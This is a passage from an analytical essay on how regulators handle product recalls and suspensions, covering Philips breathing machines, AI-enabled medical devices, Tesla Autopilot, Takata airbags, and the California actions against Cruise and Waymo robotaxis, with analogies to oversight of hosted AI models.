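In July the FDA put the recall in Class I, the most serious hazard class, while doctors were advising some patients to keep using the same machine. The advice didn't contradict the classification, which describes only the danger from the device. No single instruction would have suited every patient. A person kept alive by a ventilator would almost certainly die without it, a danger that outweighs any plausible risk from the foam, while someone with mild sleep apnea who can manage by sleeping on one side loses little by stopping.

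But doctors could not weigh the two risks properly without knowing how dangerous the foam was. In March 2022 the FDA found the information on Philips' website too vague for them to make informed decisions. That June, the FDA's *FAQs on Philips Respironics Ventilator, BiPAP Machine, and CPAP Machine Recalls* noted that Philips had still not supplied all the information the agency had requested about the chemicals. The FDA suggested that ventilator users ask their health care provider about a filter to catch foam particles, but cautioned that filters could restrict airflow and that Philips' data had not shown they reduced the risk.

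Replacements took much longer than Philips had planned. In September 2021 the company expected to finish its repair and replacement programme in about 12 months. That month the FDA added CPAP and BiPAP machines to its list of devices in shortage, where they stayed until July 2023. The FDA told Philips that serving patients in the order they registered could leave those at greatest risk waiting. By March 2022 patients could submit medical details to be considered for earlier replacement. In April 2023 the FDA corrected the company's public count of 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", which included kits that Philips had shipped only to its own repair centres.

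The repairs brought new faults. Philips replaced the foam with silicone foam, but during the 2021 inspection the FDA learned that a similar device sold abroad had failed a test for chemical emissions. In some repaired ventilators, the new foam could come loose and block the air inlet. Philips also gave some repaired sleep machines wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them deliver the wrong treatment or none.

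### The 2022 orders and the 2024 decree

The FDA's mandatory recall power was of little use here, because it excludes devices held by individuals, and most sleep machines are in patients' homes. The agency turned instead to the other two powers in section 518.

On 10 March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify users, suppliers and health care providers, because it had found the company's own efforts inadequate. Philips had to trace patients through the businesses that had supplied them, or get proof that those businesses had passed on the warning. On 2 May the FDA proposed a second order, which would have required a plan to repair, replace or refund devices made after November 2015, but it did not issue that order. According to Philips' explanation of the agreement, the company began negotiating a consent decree in July. A court entered the decree on 9 April 2024, almost three years after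 the recall began.

The decree included what the FDA had sought in the proposed order and went considerably further. According to the FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics Following Recall*, Philips could not resume normal production and sales at several US facilities until it had completed the recall work and the FDA had confirmed in writing that the company met manufacturing and reporting rules. Philips generally could not export models needed for the recall until it had served registered US patients, was meeting its deadlines and had 12 months of stock. Patients would receive a new or repaired machine or, for some models, a partial refund.

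The government alleged that Philips had broken manufacturing rules and failed to report corrections to its devices, so it did not have to prove that the foam had made anyone ill. The FDA's case against Baxter had also rested partly on poor quality control. Such violations give regulators useful leverage because inspectors can document them while scientists are still arguing about the harm.

The decree also protected people who still relied on Philips by letting the company keep making devices that the FDA considered "medically necessary", along with parts for machines already in use. By April 2024 the FDA believed that other manufacturers could meet demand for sleep machines, so it had much more freedom to punish Philips than in 2021, when the same restrictions would have worsened the shortage.

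Jeff Shuren, the director of the FDA's device centre, called this the first time a company had offered a payment for a recalled device under a consent decree. Baxter's customers had received refunds in 2010, but under a later order rather than the decree itself.

Philips said it had by then dealt with more than 99% of registered sleep machines worldwide and was still working on the ventilators, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal court, Philips Respironics enter consent decree*. The figure excludes unregistered machines, some of whose owners may not have heard about the recall.

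### What later testing showed

Philips now describes the recall as a precaution. In a statement carried by Sleep Review, the company said it had relied on limited early data and assumed the worst case. It then had five independent laboratories test the foam. Brusco (2023) reports that Philips found little visible foam breakdown in the first-generation DreamStation sleep machines it inspected. The company concluded that their emissions were unlikely to cause appreciable harm, even in machines that users had cleaned with ozone, which speeds up the breakdown.

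The FDA did not accept this conclusion. In October 2023 it judged the testing inadequate to evaluate the risks fully, and Philips agreed to do more, according to Drugwatch's *FDA Dissatisfied With Philips CPAP Testing Following Recall* (2023). In mid-2026 the agency's *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* still listed further results as awaiting its review. The decree required an independent expert to assess the testing of the new silicone foam, but that assessment does not resolve the dispute over the old foam.

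Reports of deaths do not settle the question either. The FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021, according to GAO. If 1% of 15 million users die in an ordinary year, that is 150,000 deaths from all causes, so 500 reports could easily be coincidence. Deaths caused by the foam could also far outnumber the reports, because many people would not think to connect a death with the foam. Comparing illness rates among users of Philips machines and users of other brands would give better evidence. Philips agreed in April 2024 to pay $1.1 billion to settle US injury and medical monitoring claims, according to AARC, the professional association for respiratory therapists. Companies settle lawsuits for many reasons, so the settlement does not show that the foam caused harm.

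If Philips is right, the foam did little damage, and patients who stopped treatment while they waited may have been harmed more by the recall than by the machines. But if the FDA's doubts are justified, people inhaled something harmful for years while complaints accumulated. Five years after the recall, the FDA still lacked the evidence to determine which was true, largely because it relied on Philips to produce it.

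### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA has also authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans or heart recordings. Nearly all came to market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to test the device on new patients in a prospective trial.

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counted 162 recalls among 878 AI-enabled devices authorised between 1997 and March 2024, and compared their causes with the causes of recalls of other devices.

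| | AI-enabled devices | Software-related devices | All other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 162 | 9,639 | 43,100 |
| Software causes | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Cause still under investigation | 23% | 6% | 9% |

Software design alone accounted for 42% of the AI recalls, and manufacturers were still investigating nearly a quarter of the AI recalls. Excluding unresolved cases, software caused 60% of AI recalls, compared with 41% of recalls of software-related devices. With those cases included, the two groups look much alike. The FDA's categories do not separate a mistake by an AI model from an ordinary programming error, so the study cannot show how many of these recalls were due to the AI itself.

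Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked at what went wrong for users in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025). Of 950 AI-enabled devices, 60 had been recalled, in a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 involved delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with AI.

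About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. However, most devices had no recall; 3.4% had one within a year and 8.2% within five years.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, either a prospective trial or a test on existing patient data. After they adjusted for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This fits the explanation that testing on patients' data catches errors before a device reaches hospitals.

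The link may not be causal. A company can test a device without reporting it in the summary, and only 60 devices had a recall, which makes it hard to separate several influences. Ownership by a publicly traded company was even more strongly associated with recalls, with 5.9 times the odds. Such companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push them to launch too soon. Their products may also have more users, who find more faults. The study leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so it probably undercounts faults in the devices that are easiest to fix.

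Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective testing or grant clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. A lapsing clearance would have given Philips a strong reason to finish its tests, since it would have lost permission to sell while the FDA waited. But a lapse could cut off hospitals that rely on a device, so the FDA would need some arrangement for them, such as the certificates of medical necessity that kept Baxter's pumps in service.

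## Tesla Autopilot: vehicle recalls carried out by over-the-air update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States. The recall covered every car with Autosteer, the steering part of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The remedy was an over-the-air update, so no owner had to visit a workshop. By the end of March 2024 about 90% of the cars had the update. Less than four weeks later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because it had already counted 20 crashes in updated cars.

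Philips struggled for years to get new breathing machines to patients. Tesla could deliver its remedy easily, but the defect lay partly in how drivers behaved, which software could change only indirectly.

### From complaint to completion report

An NHTSA investigation often begins with complaints from owners, and anyone can petition the agency to open one. The agency usually opens a preliminary evaluation to see whether the complaints form a pattern. If they do, it may move to an engineering analysis, in which it tests vehicles and studies failures in depth. In November 2026, for example, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of a child car seat after five reports of a chest clip breaking into pieces. It also opened an engineering analysis of several Honda and Acura models after 701 complaints that engines would not restart once the stop-start system shut them off.

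Some investigations end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

If NHTSA thinks a vehicle has a safety defect, it normally shows the manufacturer its findings and asks for a recall. A company that refuses faces a slower, formal process. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* explains that a panel would then consider whether the agency needs to force a recall. NHTSA must let the company respond before ordering a recall, and the company can challenge the order in court. Most manufacturers file the recall themselves before NHTSA orders one, including when the remedy is an over-the-air update.

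NHTSA has less immediate power than the FAA, which can ground every aircraft of a type within hours. NHTSA's recall powers apply to manufacturers, not drivers, so it can urge people to leave a car parked but cannot make them do so.

A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and write to owners within 60 days of the report. According to RecallCheck's *Vehicle Safety Recalls*, the company must then repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price, at no charge, for at least 15 years after the first sale. The company also reports every quarter how many vehicles it has fixed. If a remedy appears to have failed, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did in October 2026 after owners of Ford Maverick pickups complained that their rear-view cameras still froze after a recall repair.

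Tesla's Autopilot recall was formally voluntary, but NHTSA pressed the company into it. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the two met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023 to discuss the agency's concerns and its expectation of a voluntary recall. On 5 December Tesla decided to conduct one "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It filed the report on 12 December, the last day allowed, and planned to send owners recall letters 60 days later.

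### How NHTSA got its leverage

Congress created the legal basis for vehicle recalls in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which provided for federal safety standards and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. Owners could still be charged for repairs until 1974, when Congress required manufacturers to fix defects for free. This encouraged owners to respond to recalls, but it also gave manufacturers more reason to deny that a defect existed, so NHTSA needed evidence to refute them.

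The Firestone tyre failures showed how much evidence NHTSA was missing. In the 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres began to separate, often on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. Ford replaced tyres in several other countries before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2000, but US law did not require the company to tell the agency. Regulators eventually linked the tyres to more than 200 deaths in the United States. Later in 2000, Congress passed the TREAD Act, which required manufacturers to report safety campaigns abroad and regularly send NHTSA early-warning data, such as claims of death and injury, warranty claims and consumer complaints.

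NHTSA still uses these reports. When it began looking into burns from side airbags in Ford Explorers in November 2026, it had eight complaints from owners and four early-warning reports of death or injury.

Early-warning data is less useful for driver-assistance software. A driver who crashes while looking at a phone may not think to blame the car, and there is no broken part to prompt a warranty claim. Tesla found only nine warranty claims that might relate to the Autopilot defect.

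In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance or automated driving systems. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the system switched off just beforehand. The order greatly improved the evidence against Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of the investigation, counts 467 relevant crashes. Of these, 421 appeared in reports under the order or in the media, but only 12 in owner complaints and 10 in early-warning reports of death or injury.

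The order does not require companies to report how far their cars travel with the system on, however, so NHTSA can count crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged the agency to collect this mileage and objected that Tesla routinely redacts details of its crashes as confidential business information.

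The reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

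Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. It is a Level 2 system, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021 to study 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023. It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault, or no sign that Autopilot had been on.

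The rest fell into three groups, which NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes in detail:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

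The frontal crashes were the best evidence that drivers had stopped paying attention. For 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

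These drivers had satisfied the checks that Autopilot used to decide whether they were engaged. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted their inputs and then turned Autosteer off, whereas the other manufacturers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" made matters worse by suggesting that the driver was not in control.

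Tesla could argue that this evidence leaves out the crashes that Autopilot prevented. NHTSA had no reliable crash rate to test that argument, because Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The agency relied instead on the details of each crash. These were enough to show a defect, since a system can prevent some crashes while its poor design causes others that the manufacturer could have avoided. They did not establish whether drivers would have been safer without Autopilot.

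That matters for whether Tesla should have switched the feature off while NHTSA investigated. The daily disruption, *d*, would have been small, since owners could still have driven their cars. NHTSA's figures imply about two fatal frontal crashes a year up to August 2022 and four in the following year, which suggests roughly five to nine during the 28 months between the opening of the investigation and the recall. Switching Autopilot off would have prevented some of them if drivers had paid more attention when steering for themselves. But *s*, the harm from ordinary driving in place of Autopilot, was unknown, and nobody outside Tesla could estimate it well without mileage data. Suspending Autopilot temporarily in a random sample of cars would have given a much better estimate, though owners who had paid for the feature could reasonably have complained.

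### What the update changed

Tesla admitted in its recall report that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Reuters' *Tesla recalling 2 million US vehicles over Autopilot safeguards* (2023) reported NHTSA's blunter description, "foreseeable misuse". NHTSA listed the update's five parts in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), its letter to Tesla that May.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
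|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | An optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk; accidental steering then turns off cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot started | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
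| Drivers stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings were hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The second change was a compromise. Tesla designed basic Autosteer for highways where vehicles enter and leave by ramps, but the update still let drivers use it on other roads. Blocking it there would have dealt with that problem more directly, but it would also have taken the feature away from drivers who used it carefully.

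On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened the new inquiry, described in its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). The 20 crashes in updated cars included all three earlier types: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental switch-offs.

Those 20 crashes prove that the update did not remove the hazard, but it may still have reduced it. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these three types, about 18 a month. At that rate, about 80 would have occurred between the start of the update and the new inquiry, or about 40 if the average car had the update for half that time. The lower count may mean that the update prevented many crashes, or that NHTSA had not yet received all the reports. To find out, the agency asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with Autopilot on, both with and without the update.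 With those figures it could calculate crash rates, which it cannot do from the data collected under the crash-reporting order alone.

Apart from crash counts, NHTSA had concerns about the update's warnings and settings. With the cabin camera covered, staff at its test centre found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In cars already on the road, the setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default, and owners who never opened the menu to turn it on were still counted as having received the whole remedy. Owners who did turn it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

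Better monitoring might not have been enough either. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers tend to rely too much on a system once it takes over the steering, and that their minds can wander while their eyes stay on the road. She doubted that any monitoring technology could "force you to pay attention". If she is right, stricter monitoring would still not prevent all of these crashes. To prevent the rest, Tesla would have to limit where Autopilot works or improve its ability to avoid obstacles on its own.

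An over-the-air update can work well when the fault is in the car. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power steering failures in about 376,000 Teslas, which the company had recalled and fixed remotely the year before (Quartz, 2026). The result is harder to predict when an update has to change how people or software behave on the road. Waymo's driverless cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software recall.

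By early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion to the Autopilot inquiry. Meanwhile, it had stepped up a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which also requires a driver's supervision. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and had moved to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars by March 2026 (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). E&E News reports that the agency's concern about how the system handles poor visibility stems from nine incidents, including one death.

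### Completion rates

Software recalls reach far more cars than workshop recalls. Tesla had updated 1,821,966 cars under the Autopilot recall by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) shows even better results for Tesla's update to help cars detect an unlatched hood.

For comparison, three Tesla recalls involved physical parts: airbags that could tear (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026)), incorrect airbags (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026)), and a suspension link that could separate (NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V235* (2026)).

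| Recall | Type of remedy | Cars recalled | Share fixed | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | 8 quarters |
| Hood detection | Software | 1,849,638 | 99.3% | 8 quarters |
| Airbag that could tear | Parts | 487 | 75% | 6 quarters |
| Incorrect airbag | Parts | 194 | 76% | 8 quarters |
| Suspension link | Parts | 422 | 80% | About 3 years |

The gap was even wider in the first quarterly report, when Tesla had fixed 90% of cars in the Autopilot recall but only 25% in the recall of airbags that could tear. The parts recalls covered very few cars, so their exact percentages mean little, and a company might try harder to reach owners in a large recall. But all five recalls involved the same manufacturer, so differences between owners are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

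The Autopilot update took months to reach most of the fleet. Tesla began updating certain cars around 12 December 2023 and scheduled others for later. Two years later, 98.8% of the roughly two million recalled cars had the update and 23,728 did not. Tesla reported none of the cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of a fleet dating back to 2012, so the share of cars still in use that have the update is probably higher.

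These rates measure the share of recalled vehicles that received the remedy. A mechanic who replaces a faulty suspension link with a sound one has removed the fault, so in that kind of recall the rate is close to the share of vehicles fixed. For Autopilot, NHTSA could have a completion rate of nearly 99% and still not know how many crashes the update had prevented.

### Takata: too few parts for the cars that needed them

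Software updates cannot fix some defects. The Japanese supplier Takata made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that can degrade after years of heat and humidity. In a crash, a degraded inflator may burst and throw metal fragments at the vehicle's occupants. The recalls grew to about 67 million inflators in the United States, the largest vehicle recall in the country's history. Ruptures have killed more than two dozen people there.

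Manufacturers could not make replacement parts fast enough for everyone. In November 2015 NHTSA took the unusual step of coordinating the work of many car companies and told them to supply parts first for the vehicles most likely to hurt someone. Older cars and cars from hot, humid places such as Florida had priority. By the end of 2016 the agency had sorted the vehicles into 12 priority groups, each with a date by which companies had to have enough parts. Some owners first received a new inflator of the same risky design, which was safer than an old one because it had not yet had time to degrade, and had to return later for a permanent replacement.

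Most owners kept driving while they waited. The main exception was owners of certain Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003. In June 2016, NHTSA urged them not to drive these cars until a dealer had made the repair, because tests showed that some of the inflators had as much as a 50% chance of rupturing when the airbag deployed.

A rough calculation shows why the advice differed. The United States has about six million police-reported crashes a year and 280 million vehicles. If airbags deploy in 18% of those crashes, they deploy in about one vehicle in 260 each year. With a 50% chance of rupture per deployment, an airbag would rupture in one car in 520 each year. With a 0.5% chance, a figure chosen for illustration, it would be one in 52,000. By comparison, the country has about one road death a year for every 7,000 vehicles. The first group therefore faced a large extra danger, but the danger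 to the second was small enough that many families would reasonably keep driving to work while they waited.

Disconnecting the airbag would usually have been a mistake as well, because an inflator with a 0.5% chance of rupturing still works as intended in 199 deployments out of 200.

The 1974 duty to repair was useful here because it falls on the company that built the car. Car companies still had to replace Takata's inflators free of charge after Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

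### Whether an update should count as a recall

Elon Musk has long objected to the word "recall" for a fix that needs no workshop visit, and Tesla's supporters agree. An owner who reads that Tesla has recalled two million cars may imagine a mechanical failure and a long wait for an appointment. People who hear the word too often may also start ignoring notices that require action, such as an airbag replacement.

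They also argue that the label punishes a company for making its cars safer. In 2021, before the large recall, Tesla sent cars an Autopilot update to help them detect emergency lights. NHTSA asked whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, described the update as a proactive improvement, not a response to a defect. The argument has some merit, because if every safety improvement amounted to admitting a defect, manufacturers might hold improvements back for fear of lawsuits.

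In the letter that Teslarati quoted, NHTSA says the law requires a recall whenever a manufacturer determines that its vehicles have a safety defect, regardless of how it delivers the remedy. Filing a recall also produces a public description of the defect, letters to owners and a quarterly count of repaired cars. A company that fixes a defect with an ordinary update can avoid all three. In June 2026, NHTSA received a petition accusing Ford of doing this. The petitioner alleges that Ford knew why some of its truck and van engines were failing and released software to raise their idle speed, but neither filed a recall nor told owners. NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate.

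The Autopilot case favours NHTSA's view. Around the time of the recall, Tesla released two other updates, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. It left both out of the recall, and NHTSA asked why. Loss of grip accounted for 145 of the 467 crashes in the agency's analysis, so an update aimed at that problem is hard to see as a mere improvement. A gentler name, such as "safety update", would address the complaint that the word "recall" alarms owners, as long as the same duties still applied.

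Software also makes it easier for a company to weaken a remedy later. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the stricter attention checks that apply just after Autopilot starts, and NHTSA asked it to explain why it made the change and what effect it had. The change may have been sensible, since drivers tend to ignore warnings that go off too often. But a car that Tesla counted as fixed in January could behave differently by April without its owner doing anything. The developer of a hosted AI model could similarly relax a safeguard after a regulator had accepted it, so the regulator would need notice of later changes as well as proof of the original fix.

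## Cruise and Waymo: suspending or restricting a driverless fleet

A driverless taxi company runs its own cars, so it can change or stop the whole fleet without asking any owner, whereas Tesla had to send its Autopilot remedy to two million cars it had already sold. California has twice used its permits to restrict such a company. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from freeways but let it keep carrying passengers in cities.

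### Why a driverless fleet resembles a hosted model

A driverless fleet is like a hosted AI model in that one company operates every unit. The cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in the others. In early November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco.

The service also depends on government permission. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit before hearing the company's objections, whereas NHTSA must hear them before it orders a recall.

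The city where the cars drive has less power over them than the state does. San Francisco had asked the Commission to impose safety requirements before letting driverless cars expand there, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the Commission authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate in the city anyway. The City Attorney was still objecting to "unlimited expansion" when the DMV suspended Cruise two months later.

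### What Cruise told regulators about the crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and failed to detect that she was underneath. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

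By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise commissioned with General Motors and later published (Cruise, 2024). Senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the initial collision. For that day's briefings with officials, they planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the briefings, and in several of them a poor internet connection probably disrupted the video.

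| Agency | What it learned on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging | 3 October |
| NHTSA | The spoken summary and written report both left out the dragging | 3 October, as a file sent after the meeting |
| DMV | Officials left the meeting unaware that the car had moved again | 13 October |
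| Public Utilities Commission | By phone, that the car had stopped immediately | 19 October |

The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting on 3 October. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the whole video or tried to, but the firm did not interview the regulators, and a forensic search could not establish which version staff had shown. In a sworn declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), a Commission employee denied that Cruise had offered her any video, but a Cruise employee remembered offering it.

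These disputes make little difference to how Cruise should have behaved. Its own investigators wrote that the company should have described the dragging aloud in every meeting, whatever the video showed.

### Why a software fix did not bring Cruise back

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless deployment and testing with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but that would not delay the suspension, and police could impound any car that violated it. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but allowed Cruise to keep testing with a safety driver in the car. KQED reported that the Commission soon suspended Cruise's passenger permit too.

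Cruise then went further than California required. By 27 October it had paused driverless service in all its markets, including Arizona and Texas. On 2 November, nine days after the suspension, it filed a recall of 950 driving systems and reported that it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary after the crash. But in June 2024, more than seven months later, the Commission kept the passenger permit suspended and gave no date for restoring it, according to NBC Bay Area.

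The update dealt with only part of what the DMV wanted. Before the DMV would consider restoring the permits, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash and show that it had tested its changes. It also had to explain why it had not shared complete data at first, and what it had changed to make sure it would in future.

The timing also suggests that the loss of trust mattered. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but suspended Cruise only 11 days later. At a meeting on 16 October, officials accused the company of misleading them. The DMV may have needed the time to investigate, and the dragging alone gave it legal grounds to act, so nobody can be sure what it would have done if Cruise had been open from the start.

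A regulator has good reason to treat poor disclosure as a safety problem. It estimates *h*, the harm from leaving the cars in service, largely from data the company collects. If the company leaves out the worst part of one crash, the regulator has to allow for omissions elsewhere. Milder measures also become less attractive. The DMV could have limited Cruise to quiet streets or daytime hours, but it would have had to rely on Cruise to report honestly whether the limits were working.

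The penalties that followed were small, and all of them concerned Cruise's disclosures rather than the crash itself:

- The Commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information.
- NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, as Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported. Cruise also had to file regular reports and meet the agency every quarter (Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*).
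- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which they can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

These fines total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits ended Cruise's driverless service in California, and the company cut 24% of its workforce in December 2023. The threat of a suspension gives a company a much stronger reason to be candid than fines of this size do.

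Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Waymo: off the freeways, still in the cities

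Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones began months before the ban. Its cars drove into active work zones in May 2026, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 of them (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The recall did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, cites recall documents listing eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

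On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the zones contained workers and equipment. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had been using freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A wider pause made sense because a car that misreads a closed lane in California would probably misread one in Arizona. A state regulator can influence a national service, although Waymo could have kept driving on freeways outside California.

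Within days Waymo also filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers reported that Waymo had fixed one of the problems with software before filing the recall, but was still working on a remedy for the other as of 30 November. In the meantime, Waymo kept its cars off freeways to avoid the closed lanes.

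A partial restriction suited the closed-lane fault because the fault was tied to a type of road. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, and anyone who sees one there knows it has broken the rule. Passengers in cities keep the service, though some trips take longer. Cruise's fault had no such boundary, since it could have injured someone on any street where a pedestrian ended up under a car. The freeway ban also only partly addresses the police-signal problem, because police direct traffic on city streets too.

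An AI developer could restrict a hosted model this cleanly if the danger came from a distinct feature, such as web browsing or code execution. Restricting a subject is harder because the line between harmless and dangerous chemistry questions is not as clear as the start of a freeway on a map, and a user can reword a question until the model answers it.

The DMV still has to decide how much evidence would show that Waymo has fixed the fault. Waymo had nine episodes in 40 days, counting the three incursions on 9 November as one. If a new version changed nothing, it would have about a 4% chance of going two weeks without an episode, assuming the same amount of freeway driving. Two weeks without an episode would therefore be fairly good evidence of some improvement. Showing with similar confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about four and a half months without an episode.

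Because the June recall did not end the incursions, the DMV has good reason to demand the longer test. Waymo could presumably gather some of the evidence with a safety driver in the car, since the restriction applied to its driverless permits. It could also stage lane closures on a test track. This would produce more closures in a day than the fleet encounters by chance, but staged closures may be easier to handle than real ones.

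### Whether human drivers would cause more injuries

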